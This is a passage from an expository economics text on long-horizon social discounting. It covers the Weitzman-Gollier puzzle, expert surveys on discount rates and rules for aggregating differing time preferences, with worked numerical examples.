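At 1% or 7% over 100 years, she therefore accepts any project that pays more than £5.42 per £1, which is the threshold Weitzman's formula gives. The future-value calculation now gives the same threshold. By year 100 she consumes about 403 times as much in the 7% future as in the 1% future, so an extra pound in the 7% future adds about 1/403 as much welfare. The weight on the 7% future, k₂(100), drops from one-half to about a quarter of one per cent. Each future then contributes £2.71 to the average debt, which is £5.42 instead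 of £550.

If η is above 1, the agent spends more today when she learns that the return is high. An extra pound today is then worth less to her, so qᵢ shifts towards the low returns and the correct discount rate is below Weitzman's. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, proves this and that Weitzman's rate is too low if η is below 1. He also shows that, as with simple averaging, the rate is flat if returns vary independently from year to year.

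Gollier's other 2009 paper, published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2010, has a numerical example. The return is 2% or 8% with equal probability, δ is 2% and η is 2. The agent consumes 2% of her wealth in the first year if the return is low and 5% if it is high. Because η is 2, an extra pound today is worth 6.25 times as much to her if the return is low, so the weight on the low return rises from 50% to 86%. The discount rate for short horizons is 2.8%, although the mean return is 5%. For 100 years it is 2.15%, compared with 2.7% under Weitzman's formula.

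The example also shows a weakness in the resolution. On hearing good news, this agent consumes two and a half times what she would on hearing bad news, and Gollier doubts that any society could react so quickly. He reworks the example with first-year consumption fixed at 3.5% of wealth in both futures. Consumption then shrinks by 1.5% a year after bad news or grows by 4.5% a year after good news. This plan is no longer optimal, so the equation linking mᵢ(0) and mᵢ(t) fails and the rules again give different rates. For a benefit in 100 years, his formulas give a discount rate of about 2.7% if all gains and losses fall today, 2.0% if they all fall at the end, and −0.3% if people bear the cost today and enjoy the benefit when it arrives.

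Gollier concludes that, without an optimal plan, one cannot choose the discount rate independently of who pays and who benefits. He finds it hard to believe that consumption over several centuries follows an optimal plan. This is a serious qualification for a theorem about the far future, since no single person lives long enough to carry out the plan.

### Freeman's defence of present values

Freeman thought the puzzle could be solved without giving up risk neutrality. In the usual models, η measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Freeman separates the two, using a planner who is indifferent to risk but still prefers smooth consumption over time. The planner knows how much people consume today, and the interest rate depends on how much they expect to consume later.

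In that economy, high interest rates coincide with high future consumption, so money invested today grows most in the futures where an extra pound adds the least welfare. Averaging future values counts every pound equally, so more uncertainty about the rate makes investing at that rate look better even as its expected contribution to welfare falls. Freeman shows that the present-value test approves exactly the projects that raise expected welfare, while the future-value test can reject some of them, and concludes that Weitzman was right to average present values.

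Freeman's paper went through open peer review before its journal publication in 2010. In *Comments on Mark C. Freeman*, a referee objected that Gollier had already come round to roughly the same conclusion, and that Freeman described planners as risk-neutral but used curved utility functions to explain much of his argument. Freeman's separation of the two attitudes answers the second objection. But his result depends on the same condition as the logarithmic case, which is that consumption today is already fixed. A pound today is therefore worth the same in every future, and the plain probabilities are the correct weights. Gollier later objected that risk neutrality is hard to accept over such long periods.

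### When people learn the rate gradually

In all these models, people learn everything about the future return immediately after they decide. Gollier dropped this assumption in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, which circulated in 2014 and appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2016. In his model, consumption is like a harvest that nobody can store, and people learn only gradually how fast it will grow.

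A planner who is owed a guaranteed payment in 60 years can borrow against it in year 30 at the interest rate of that year. She doesn't know today how much she will be able to borrow, but it will be more if interest rates are low. If changes in growth tend to last, interest rates will be low when people have turned out poorer than expected. In that case, the claim on the payment is worth most when people need money most, so it works as insurance. Gamma discounting averages the possible sums and leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues the payment and its discount rate is too high.

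Gollier calculates the size of the error in an economy with η = 2 and δ = 0. Growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 4%, and the average itself is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1%. The correct discount rate for 100 years is 1.68%, while gamma discounting gives 2.51%. At the correct rate, a pound received in a century is worth about 2.3 times as much today as it is under gamma discounting. In another example, people learn the growth rate only after 30 years. For a horizon of 60 years, the correct rate is then 2.68%, while gamma discounting gives 3.66%.

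These figures are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. The correct rate in the 100-year example is ηg − ½η²(σ² + σ₀²t), where g is expected growth, σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and σ₀ is the uncertainty about its average. With Gollier's numbers, this rate turns negative after 184 years because consumption in the model might shrink for centuries. If high consumption went with low interest rates, the gamma rate would be too low instead.

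Gollier concludes more generally that no social preference of the standard kind supports gamma discounting in general. For any utility function, he can describe an economy in which gamma discounting gives the wrong rate. Finding the right rate requires knowing how interest rates vary with consumption, which a list of possible rates and their probabilities does not show. He also equates averaging present values with a hypothesis about bond prices that is inconsistent with much financial data.

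However, gamma discounting is correct in this economy for any utility function if people learn everything at once. In the 2010 article it was correct only for logarithmic utility, because the agent there can change how much she consumes today when the news arrives. Here people live off a harvest they cannot store, so they have to consume what there is. In both cases Weitzman's formula is exact when a pound today is worth the same whatever the news.

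Gollier still favours discount rates that fall over time. If shocks to growth persist, uncertainty about consumption accumulates, and a prudent society should invest more in safe benefits for the distant future. He therefore calls Weitzman's 2001 paper "mostly right, but for the wrong reasons".

### Szekeres's dissent

Szabolcs Szekeres rejects the whole reconciliation. In two working papers, *Testing Gollier and Weitzman's Solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle"* (2016) and *Why expected discount factors yield incorrect expected present values* (2018), he argues that the puzzle comes from a mistake in Weitzman's formula. The present value of a future sum is the amount someone would have to invest today to obtain it. If £1 invested today grows on average to F(t), the present value of £1 received at time t should be 1/F(t). Weitzman used A(t), which is larger.

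Szekeres considers a payment of $1 in 200 years when interest rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely. Under Weitzman's method, that payment is worth 6.8 cents today. But 6.8 cents invested for 200 years would grow on average to $746, so paying 6.8 cents now for $1 then looks like a gross waste. Szekeres puts the correct value at less than a hundredth of a cent, which implies a discount rate of 4.65%, and he concludes that for a risk-neutral investor the discount rate rises with the time horizon.

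The arithmetic is right, but the outcomes being averaged are very uneven. The 6.8 cents would grow to $1,491 if the rate is 5% and to 50 cents if it is 1%, so the investor has a 50% chance of ending up with less than the promised dollar. Szekeres's much smaller sum would leave her with less than a tenth of a cent at 1%. His definition works if a surplus in one future fully makes up for a shortfall in the other, as it does for someone who cares only about the average amount of money at the end. Whether it does so in general is the point in dispute between the two rules, and a definition of present value cannot settle it.

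He makes a stronger case that Gollier and Weitzman changed the question. The puzzle arose under risk neutrality, and they solved it for an agent with curved utility. Gollier has a good reply, which is that in the standard one-agent model the interest rate equals δ if every pound adds the same welfare however rich people are. There is then no uncertain rate to average, so the original puzzle combined two incompatible assumptions.

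When Szekeres adds risk aversion and assumes investors must choose before they know the rate, the discount rate for a certain payoff falls from 3.13% at 50 years to 1.85% at 500. But a project that is as risky as the market, and does well or badly when the market does, must still match the market's average return, which rises with the horizon. The falling rate therefore applies only to benefits whose size is certain, or at least unrelated to how rich people turn out to be.

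### One agent and one unknown return

The 2010 resolution concerns one agent who does not know what capital will earn. The pᵢ are her probabilities, the rᵢ are returns at which she can move money from one date to another, and the mᵢ measure her own welfare. Gollier treats disagreement between people about growth or patience separately, as a problem of combining different beliefs or preferences.

Suppose instead that Ann discounts at 1% and Ben at 7% because they disagree about how much later generations matter. They agree about all the facts, including that capital earns 4%. A bank would offer both the same loan at 4%, so their discount rates are not returns that either could earn. Nothing they learn tomorrow will show which of them was right. The reconciliation depends on the equation linking mᵢ(0) to mᵢ(t), and that equation has no counterpart here.

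An analyst who averages Ann's and Ben's discount factors gives a pound today a weight of 1 for both people, so a pound in year 100 has a weight of 0.37 for Ann and 0.0009 for Ben. She could instead give a pound in year 100 a weight of 1 for both, and then a pound today would have a weight of 2.7 for Ann and 1,097 for Ben. Neither choice changes what Ann or Ben thinks of any project, but the £54.6 million project passes if she averages the weights on the first scale and fails on the second. Gollier and Weitzman could fix the scale because all the gains and losses in their model belonged to one agent, whose marginal utility made them comparable. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to compare Ann's valuation with Ben's, so it doesn't justify averaging the two.

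## Were the experts forecasting a fact or stating a value?

Because Weitzman's question allowed both forecasts and ethical judgements, nobody knows which his 2,160 economists gave. Freeman and Groom blame the wording, since "real interest rate" suggests a market forecast, while the mention of climate change could just as easily have prompted ethical views. They show that each reading needs its own formula and that the choice changes the social cost of carbon by a factor of three, but they don't try to decide which reading the economists had in mind.

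If the economists were forecasting, there is a true discount rate that everyone will eventually know, and those who named other rates were wrong, so the spread of answers reflects uncertainty. If they were making ethical judgements, no later event will show who was right, and they would still disagree if they all had the same facts. In that case, the spread reflects heterogeneity in their values.

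### What a larger survey changes

Suppose 10 economists answer 1% and another 10 answer 7%. Weitzman's average gives 1.7% for a horizon of 100 years, and still does if 1,000 economists choose each answer. That makes sense if the economists are stating values, because asking more people measures the split more precisely but doesn't narrow it.

Weitzman's method makes much less sense for forecasts. Freeman and Groom (2010) argued in *Gamma Discounting and the Combination of Forecasts* that it treats each expert as either right or wrong, so in this example the true rate can't be 4%. Forecasters are usually all wrong to some degree, and their errors partly cancel when an analyst averages their answers.

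To see what this does to the formula, write each answer as rᵢ = r + eᵢ, where r is the true average interest rate up to time t and eᵢ is the expert's error. Assume that the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². The mean of n answers, r̄, then has an error with variance σ²/n. In a large survey, the planner's uncertainty about r follows a normal curve centred on r̄ with that variance. The average of exp(−rt) over such a curve is exp(−r̄t + ½t²σ²/n), so the certainty-equivalent rate is

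R(t) = r̄ − ½tσ²/n

If the experts were forecasting a fact, the rate still falls as the horizon lengthens, but it falls less as the number of replies, n, grows. This is because the fall depends on the standard error, σ/√n, which is the likely error in the mean. With 20 economists split between 1% and 7%, the formula gives 3.8% for a century, and with 2,000 it gives 4.0%. For the mean and spread of Weitzman's survey, the rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point in 400 years. Under the ethical reading, the fall depends on the standard deviation, σ, which stays the same however many people reply.

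### How many independent opinions?

Economists read the same textbooks and look at the same data, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore replace n with N, the number of independent experts whose answers would hold as much information as the whole survey. Weitzman didn't ask people how they arrived at their answers, so nobody can estimate N. Freeman and Groom tried values from 1,000 down to 12.

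| How the answers are combined | 400-year rate as a share of the short-term rate | Social cost of carbon, per ton | Nuclear decommissioning, delayed by 50 years | High Speed 2 benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma discounting | 32% | $15.93 | £13.41bn | £21.01bn |
| Forecasts, N = 12 | 72% | $5.35 | £4.88bn | £12.86bn |
| Forecasts, N = 1,000 | close to 100% | $5.69 | £5.27bn | £13.91bn |
| Flat 4% | 100% | $5.71 | £5.29bn | £13.95bn |

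At 30 years the two methods are much closer, with rates at 82% of the short-term rate under gamma discounting and 97% with 12 independent forecasters. In the decommissioning column, gamma discounting gives a cost about 20% above the 12-forecaster figure for power stations that have already closed, and 175% above it if the same bills arrive 50 years later.

All the 12-forecaster values are within 10% of the value at a flat 4%. So if the economists were forecasting, their disagreement gives almost no reason to use a falling rate.

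That conclusion depends on N, which may be lower than 12. Freeman and Groom rank the answers and assume that the correlation between two experts' errors falls with the distance between them in the ranking. Reducing the survey to 12 independent opinions then requires a correlation of almost 99% between neighbours, which sounds extreme, but 8% would be enough if every pair of economists had the same correlation. With a correlation of 25% between every pair, the survey would hold no more information than four independent opinions, however many economists replied. For example, if none of them expected a long fall in interest rates, they would all share that error.

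The spread of answers also doesn't show how uncertain each economist was. If every economist had answered 4%, the formula would give a constant rate of 4%, even if each of them thought anything from 1% to 7% was possible. An analyst who wants to know how uncertain future interest rates are would do better to study interest rates, as Newell and Pizer did.

### What the ethical reading supports

Under the ethical reading, Freeman and Groom say that gamma discounting "can be theoretically defended, although its usage remains contentious". Their example is a model in which the experts trade with one another, each with logarithmic utility and a different δ. The market's discount factor is a weighted average of theirs, and an expert's weight is proportional to her wealth multiplied by her δ. These weights are equal, as Weitzman's are, only if that product is the same for every expert, so that an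 expert with half another's δ has twice the wealth. The model also excludes any expert whose δ is zero. Other ways of combining values don't produce a falling rate. Majority voting, for instance, tends to select the median answer.

If the experts were stating values, it is reasonable to keep the whole spread of their answers, but it doesn't follow that averaging the discount factors with equal weights is the right way to combine them.

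### Pooling the facts and keeping the values apart

Few answers to Weitzman's question can have been purely one thing. Even an economist who sets r on ethical grounds usually needs a forecast of growth, because r = δ + ηg. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a mixed method, which treats growth as something the experts are jointly estimating but leaves their values as they are. If everyone uses the same η, a simple version is

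A(t) = exp(−ηḡt) · (1/n) Σ exp(−δᵢt)

where ḡ is the pooled growth forecast. Only disagreement about δ now makes the rate fall.

Suppose half of a large group of economists answer 1% because they think δ = 0 and expect growth of 1%, while the other half answer 7% because they think δ = 3% and expect growth of 4%. Everyone sets η = 1. Pooling the growth forecasts gives 2.5%, so the two halves now recommend 2.5% and 5.5%. The certainty-equivalent rate is 3.1% at 100 years and 2.7% at 400, compared with 1.7% and 1.2% when the analyst averages the original answers. In the very long run, it approaches the lowest recommended rate, which is now 2.5% instead of 1% because the pooled growth forecast has replaced the patient economists' forecast of 1%.

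An analyst can do this only if the survey asked about growth and δ separately, and Weitzman's did not.

### Asking about each part

Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues ran such a survey in 2014. They found 627 people who had published on social discounting in 103 leading economics journals since 2000. Of these, 197 replied in time, 185 of them with numbers. The respondents included 12 of the 13 members of a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting.

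The survey asked experts to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations. They gave global averages for horizons beyond 100 years and assumed that the projects' payoffs had already been adjusted for risk.

| Question | Mean | Median | Most common | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per head (g) | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | 0.91 | −2% to 5% |
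| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 1.47 | 0% to 8% |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 to 5 |
| Real risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 1.32 | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate (r) | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 1.62 | 0% to 10% |
| Lowest acceptable r | 1.12% | 1% | 0% | 1.37 | −3% to 8% |
| Highest acceptable r | 4.14% | 3.5% | 3% | 2.80 | 0% to 20% |

The experts also said how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to forecasts of financial returns. On average they gave justice 62% of the weight, and 80% of them gave some weight to both. An expert who considered only justice would typically recommend an r two percentage points below that of an expert who considered only returns. If Weitzman's respondents thought similarly, most of them were mixing a value with a forecast, and neither of Freeman and Groom's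 pure formulas suits his data.

### Where the experts disagree

δ has by far the widest spread of any parameter in the table relative to its mean. But with the other parameters at their means, a change of one standard deviation in δ moves r in the Ramsey rule by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for η and 1.2 for growth, g. Better growth forecasts could therefore remove a good part of the disagreement about r, though most of it would probably remain.

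This calculation is only a rough guide, because most of the experts don't use the Ramsey rule as it stands. When Drupp and colleagues calculated δ + ηg from each expert's own answers, the mean was 3.48%, and the result equalled the expert's recommended r in only 36 cases. Most experts recommended a lower rate. Some said they had allowed for uncertainty about growth, but this would explain the gap only if they expected yearly growth to vary with a standard deviation of around 11%, about three times the figure Gollier uses. Others mentioned that environmental goods would become scarcer and more valuable, and they recommended rates about one percentage point lower.

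The experts agree more about r itself than the range of 0% to 10% suggests. A rate of 2% is acceptable to 77% of them, and 92% would accept at least one rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept Stern's 1.4% (58%) or Nordhaus's 4.5% (31%). Drupp and colleagues found no settled theory for combining the answers. They recommend 2% because more experts accept it than any other rate.

That compromise is of little use to a catastrophe model that needs δ alone, because the agreement on r does not extend to δ. Only 38% of the experts surveyed chose a δ between zero and 0.1%, which doesn't support the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's earlier claim of "a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero pure rate of time preference".

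That 38% would nevertheless dominate an average of discount factors. At the mean δ of 1.1%, welfare 400 years ahead has 1.2% of the weight of welfare today, and at the median of 0.5% it has 14%. Averaging the experts' discount factors gives a weight of at least 25%, even if the factors of everyone outside the 38% are counted as zero.

Like the British Treasury's δ, these answers may include the risk of a catastrophe. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) warns that if a survey doesn't ask about that risk separately, experts who name a positive δ may really believe that δ is zero. Drupp and colleagues didn't ask about it separately. An expert who answered 0.5% might care equally about all generations and think that humanity has a 0.5% chance of dying out each year. The 0.5% would then be a forecast, which an analyst should pool with other forecasts.

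Who replied also matters more if the experts were stating values than if they were forecasting a fact. Experts based in Europe recommended an average r of 1.91%, compared with 2.60% for those elsewhere, and were more likely to respond. A different mix of locations should make little difference to an estimate of a fact, provided that everyone is equally skilled, but it partly determines the result if the experts are stating values.

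### Risk as another source of disagreement

Weitzman asked about the expected costs and benefits of climate projects but did not say that these were adjusted for risk. Some of the spread in the experts' answers may therefore come from different views about how risky such projects are. Here, a project is riskier for society if its benefits are greatest when people are already rich. Railways tend to be most useful at such times, while intensive care beds are most useful in a pandemic, when the economy is doing badly.

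Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, put the question to 5,392 widely cited and published economists in early 2021. Of the 948 who replied, 76% thought that governments should adjust discount rates to a project's risk. Those who favoured adjustment and finished the survey recommended, on average, the following rates for benefits 10 years ahead:

| Type of benefit | Mean rate | Standard deviation |
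|---|---|---|
| Railway | 3.38% | 2.06 |
| Hospital | 2.79% | 1.90 |
| Climate | 2.28% | 2.22 |
| Risk-free | 2.30% | 1.72 |

The economists accept the principle but apply it only weakly. They add about one percentage point to the rate for a railway, whereas shares in 16 countries returned roughly six points a year more than government bills between 1870 and 2015. If hospitals are a form of insurance, their rate should be below the risk-free rate, but the average answer is half a point above it. Most respondents said they were not very familiar with social discounting, which may explain some of this.

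The answers about climate projects are ambiguous in the same way as Weitzman's. Among those who favoured adjustment, 39% wanted a lower rate for climate projects than for railways, but the figure was 46% among specialists in public and environmental economics. Gollier and colleagues can't tell from these figures whether the specialists think climate projects are less risky, which is a factual claim, or have a "green bias" or an ethical objection to discounting climate damage heavily.

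### The 2026 review for the British Treasury

The most recent survey is part of an independent review that the British Treasury commissioned. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) collected recommendations from a wide range of people who use or study discount rates. The summary gives few figures, but the answers were consistent with a risk-free rate of 2%, the same as the 2014 median, and a risk premium of about 1%. Respondents strongly favoured rates that fall over time, and many wanted the rate to vary with a project's risk.

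The review recommends a rate of 3% for the first 30 years (2% for a risk-free benefit plus 1% for risk). The forward rate then falls to 2.5%, and to 2.25% from year 76. Beyond 125 years, the review advises analysts to stop using a standard rate and assess welfare directly. Despite the support for varying rates with risk, it would allow this only in exceptional cases, because there is little good evidence on how risky British public projects are.

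The fall in the recommended rate comes entirely from growth. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found that ordinary year-to-year variation produces hardly any decline. The decline comes from the possibility that the economy will settle into a long period of slower growth, and many respondents expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Pooling opinions would not remove this uncertainty, because it concerns what the economy will do rather than how well experts can guess.

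Disagreement about δ does not affect the schedule. The review treats both 0% and 0.5% as plausible, keeps the Treasury's existing 0.5%, and advises analysts to stop testing their results at 0%. For projects that affect later generations, it recommends that analysts publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that others can debate fairness separately.

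## What happens when a planner combines people who value the future differently?

Suppose Ann's 1% and Ben's 7% are rates of pure time preference, δ, so they disagree about values. A planner who acts for both then faces a problem of social choice. She needs an aggregation rule to turn their two evaluations into one. One such rule averages their discount factors with equal weights, but others give very different answers for the same two people.

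### What a market would do

Ann and Ben can deal with part of their disagreement by trading. Ben wants to consume early and Ann doesn't mind waiting, so Ben can borrow from Ann and repay her later. Gollier and Zeckhauser worked out which discount rate such a group would use in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005). In their model, the group receives a cake at every date and divides it efficiently, meaning that no other division would help one member without hurting another.

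An efficient division maximises a weighted sum of the members' lifetime utilities. Let λᵢ be the fixed weight on person i and cᵢ her slice at time t. An extra crumb must then have the same weighted value whoever eats it:

λᵢ exp(−δᵢt) uᵢ′(cᵢ) = p(t)

If the cake stays the same size, the group's discount rate is the proportional speed at which p(t) falls. Call it D. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that each person's slice grows by Tᵢ(D − δᵢ) a year, where Tᵢ = −uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uᵢ″(cᵢ) measures her tolerance for changes in consumption. The slices must always add up to the same cake, so these changes sum to zero, which gives

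D = Σ δᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

The group's discount rate is a mean of its members' rates, weighted by how much each member tolerates changes in consumption from year to year. Someone who insists on consuming the same amount every year has a tolerance of zero, so she has no influence on the group's rate, however patient she is.

With logarithmic utility, Tᵢ equals cᵢ, so each person's weight is her share of current consumption. Each person consumes δᵢ times her wealth per year, so the initial weights are proportional to wealth times δᵢ. Jouini and colleagues (2010) use the same weighting in their model of experts who trade, which Freeman and Groom cited.

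If Ann and Ben are equally rich and the economy doesn't grow, Ben starts with seven-eighths of the cake. The group's starting rate is therefore 6.25%, compared with 4% under equal weights. Ann's share overtakes Ben's after 32 years and reaches 98% after a century, so the group's rate falls towards 1%. A unit of consumption in year 100 is worth 4.7% of a unit today, compared with 18.4% under equal weights. The two methods would agree only if Ann had seven times Ben's wealth.

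The decline also depends on the utility function. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the rate falls if tolerance rises with consumption, which is the usual assumption. With exponential utility, tolerance is the same at every level of consumption, so the weights and the rate stay constant.

This is fair to both sides as an account of trade, since Ann gets most of the later cake in return for giving up most of the earlier one. It is much less convincing as a way to combine ethical opinions. Ben's faster spending is no reason to give his view of what people owe to later generations seven times the weight of Ann's. They also can't divide a stable climate as they divide a cake, because they would both live in the same climate.

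### The conflict between unanimity and consistency

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups whose members share a stream of consumption. Each member has a constant discount rate and a well-behaved utility function. The utility functions may be identical, but at least two discount rates differ. A collective utility function ranks the possible streams for the group.

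Jackson and Yariv require this function to meet two conditions. Unanimity means that the group prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. Time consistency means that delaying two options by the same number of years never changes the choice between them. Jackson and Yariv prove that only a dictatorial rule, which always follows the same member, can satisfy both.

Averaging the discount factors respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must be inconsistent. Suppose a planner gives Ann and Ben equal weight and can fell a forest either in year 100, for 100 units of welfare, or in year 120, for 150 units. Ann and Ben represent the people who hold their views at each date.

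| When the planner decides | Value of 100 in year 100 | Value of 150 in year 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 18.4 | 22.6 |
| Year 100 | 100 | 79.9 |

Today the planner intends to wait until year 120, but in year 100 she fells the forest, although she has learned nothing new and neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind. Ann always wants to wait, and Ben always wants to fell the forest early. Today Ben discounts both options to less than a tenth of a unit, so his preference hardly affects the sum. In year 100 the early option is immediate, so his preference counts in full.

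The forward rate of any weighted average falls unless all the weight is on one person or on people who discount at the same rate. Jackson and Yariv show that any discounted-utility rule that respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, so outside those cases it must favour waiting more as both options move further into the future. In a large group whose yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on year t is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve of the kind behavioural economists use to describe impatient individuals.

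Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose payments for others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they were adding up the others' utilities, while the rest also gave some weight to equality. So most people combine preferences in a way that leads to reversals, though the experiment doesn't show that they would still approve of their choices if they were told about the reversals.

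### Sticking to the plan

The planner abandons her plan for the forest only because she resets Ann's and Ben's weights to be equal in year 100. In *Collective intertemporal choice*, Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal distinguish two easily confused properties. They call a planner time consistent if a plan that is best at one date is still best at every later date. They call her time invariant if her preferences depend only on how far away things are in time, not on the calendar year. The two properties coincide for one person with a constant discount rate, but they have very different implications for a group.

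A planner who gives up time invariance can keep the weights she gave Ann's and Ben's future welfare when she made the plan. For year 100 these are 37% for Ann and 0.09% for Ben, so she waits for the 150 as planned. She is consistent and began with no dictator, but by year 100 she is giving Ann 403 times as much weight as Ben. A colleague who started planning that year with equal weights would fell the forest. The planner would have to explain why her start date should matter so much, and it is hard to see how she could justify this to people in year 100 who share Ben's view.

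Heal and Millner offer a different reply in *Discounting Under Disagreement*. They consider a group that shares a productive resource and has a planner allocate consumption efficiently. The resulting plans are not time consistent, but they are renegotiation-proof. The members would never all agree to a revision, because any change to an efficient plan that helped one of them would hurt another. In the forest example, Ben would welcome felling in year 100 but Ann would refuse.

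This works if every change needs everyone's consent. Most governments can cancel a predecessor's plan with a simple majority, so Ann's refusal wouldn't stop them. A veto also protects whichever plan came first. If the original plan had been to fell the forest in year 100, Ben could have blocked a proposal to wait.

A planner can also accept that her later self will want to deviate, and look for a policy she would have no reason to abandon. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a company whose shareholders have different discount rates. When the planner simply averages the shareholders' valuations, there is exactly one such threshold policy, which pays dividends whenever the company's surplus exceeds a certain level. In the paper's numerical examples, that level rises with the proportion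 of patient shareholders. But for some other ways of combining the valuations, the paper shows that no such threshold policy exists.

### Averaging the rates after all

A planner could apply the mean rate, 4%, at every horizon. She would be consistent, and both Ann and Ben would influence the rate. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, show that a version of time consistency, together with some standard conditions, leads to the geometric mean of the discount factors. For Ann and Ben this is

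√[exp(−0.01t) · exp(−0.07t)] = exp(−0.04t)

If each person's discount rate is constant, taking the geometric mean of the discount factors is the same as averaging the rates. The rule avoids Jackson and Yariv's result because Chambers and colleagues require unanimity only for choices between single benefits, each received on one date. For streams with gains and losses at several dates, the rule can rank one stream above another that everyone prefers.

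Suppose a plan brings 1 unit of welfare today, takes away 20 units in year 50 and brings 50 units in year 100. Ann values it at +7.3 because she cares about the late gain. Ben values it at +0.4 because he gets a unit now and hardly cares about the later loss. The planner, discounting at 4%, values it at −0.8 and so rejects a plan that both of them want.

This is a real drawback, but perhaps not a decisive one. Because Ann and Ben support the plan for incompatible reasons, a planner could reasonably give their agreement less respect than one based on shared values. The planner has to choose between respecting unanimity about whole plans and being consistent over time.

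### Majority voting

If people vote on a single discount rate and each prefers rates closer to her own, the median rate wins. With a third person, Cath, whose δ is 4%, the result is 4%. It would still be 4% if Ben's rate were 20% or Ann's were zero, so nobody can move the result by taking a more extreme position.

The median voter loses this power if people vote on plans instead of rates. The table shows how each voter values the mixed plan and a late plan, relative to doing nothing. The late plan yields nothing today, loses 20 units in year 50 and yields 120 in year 100.

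| Plan | Ann (1%) | Cath (4%) | Ben (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed plan | +7.3 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Late plan | +32.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ann and Ben prefer the mixed plan to doing nothing, Ann and Cath prefer the late plan to the mixed plan, and Ben and Cath prefer doing nothing to the late plan. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Jackson and Yariv prove that every voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator produces such cycles, unless the set of available streams is severely restricted.

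Voting once on the rate and then applying it to every plan prevents the cycles. But every later decision follows the preferences of Cath, whose rate is moderate, even when Ann and Ben both disagree with her. This makes her a dictator in the sense of Jackson and Yariv's theorem.

### Rules for a cautious planner

*Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) summarises three rules that Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique proposed in 2018 for a planner with several discount rates. One rule averages the discount factors using weights the planner chooses. Another allows for several possible sets of weights and judges each plan by the set that gives it the lowest value. The most cautious rule judges each plan by the discount rate that gives it the lowest value.

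Suppose a project costs 1 unit of welfare today and brings 10 units in year 100. With equal weights on Ann and Ben, averaging gives a net gain of 0.84. A cautious planner who thinks Ann's weight could be anything from 40% to 60% would use 40%, and the project would still pass with a net gain of 0.48. The most cautious rule uses Ben's 7% discount rate and gives a net loss of 0.99.

That rule also rejects the opposite project, which brings 1 unit today and costs 10 in year 100, because at Ann's 1% discount rate its present value is a loss of 2.7 units. In effect, Ann and Ben can each veto any change, so the rule tends to preserve existing policy, which is cautious only if that policy is safe.

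Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a less rigid version. They add a penalty to the plan's value at each rate before taking the lowest result, and the penalty is larger for rates the planner trusts less. A rate she doubts therefore determines the result only if the plan looks very bad at that rate. They prove that if the planner also respects unanimity among a panel of experts, she considers only the rates those experts recommend. They acknowledge that their rule, though cautious, still has the problem Jackson and Yariv found, which is time inconsistency.

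### Experts who take one another into account

In all these rules, the experts state their views and somebody else combines them. Millner, in *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, instead asks what the experts would recommend if they took account of one another. To avoid the paternalism that Nordhaus saw in Stern's approach, each expert judges a future partly by how well other people will then think society is doing.

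In his simplest model there are two camps. Let V be a camp's judgement of how well things are going, U the welfare that people get this year, and w the weight a camp gives to its own side's judgement next year. Writing V′ for next year's judgement, and assuming that both camps measure welfare in the same way, we have

V(Ann) = U + exp(−δ_Ann) · [w V′(Ann) + (1 − w) V′(Ben)]

V(Ben) = U + exp(−δ_Ben) · [w V′(Ben) + (1 − w) V′(Ann)]

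If w = 1, each camp ignores the other and they disagree forever. Otherwise, Ann's evaluation of the year after next depends partly on Ben's evaluation next year, which depends partly on the evaluation of Ann's camp the year after. Over many years, this mixes the two discount rates enough that both camps use the same rate for the distant future.

If two camps have δ of 1% and 7%, and each gives the other's judgement half the weight, their shared long-run rate is 3.96%. Neither rate persists, as with the yearly coin toss between 1% and 7%. The long-run rate falls to 3.6% if each camp gives its own judgement 90% of the weight, to 1.8% at 99%, and to 1.1% at 99.9%. Millner proves that the shared rate approaches the lowest one as each camp's weight on the other approaches zero. So in his model the most patient camp sets the long-run rate only if everybody is almost completely sure of their own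 view.

Millner applied a larger version of the model to 173 complete answers from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, assuming growth of 2% a year. Even when experts gave their own views 90% of the weight, the spread of recommended discount rates for horizons beyond 50 years shrank by a factor of more than eight. This result assumes the experts hadn't already allowed for other people's opinions when they answered.

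A later paper by Millner, *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), derives a similar agreement from planners' doubts about their own discount rates. Each planner has a rate but accepts that she may come to favor a different one next period. Chambers and colleagues report that planners then agree on a long-run rate. If they think they are unlikely to change their minds, this rate is close to the lowest that any of them would have chosen without that doubt.

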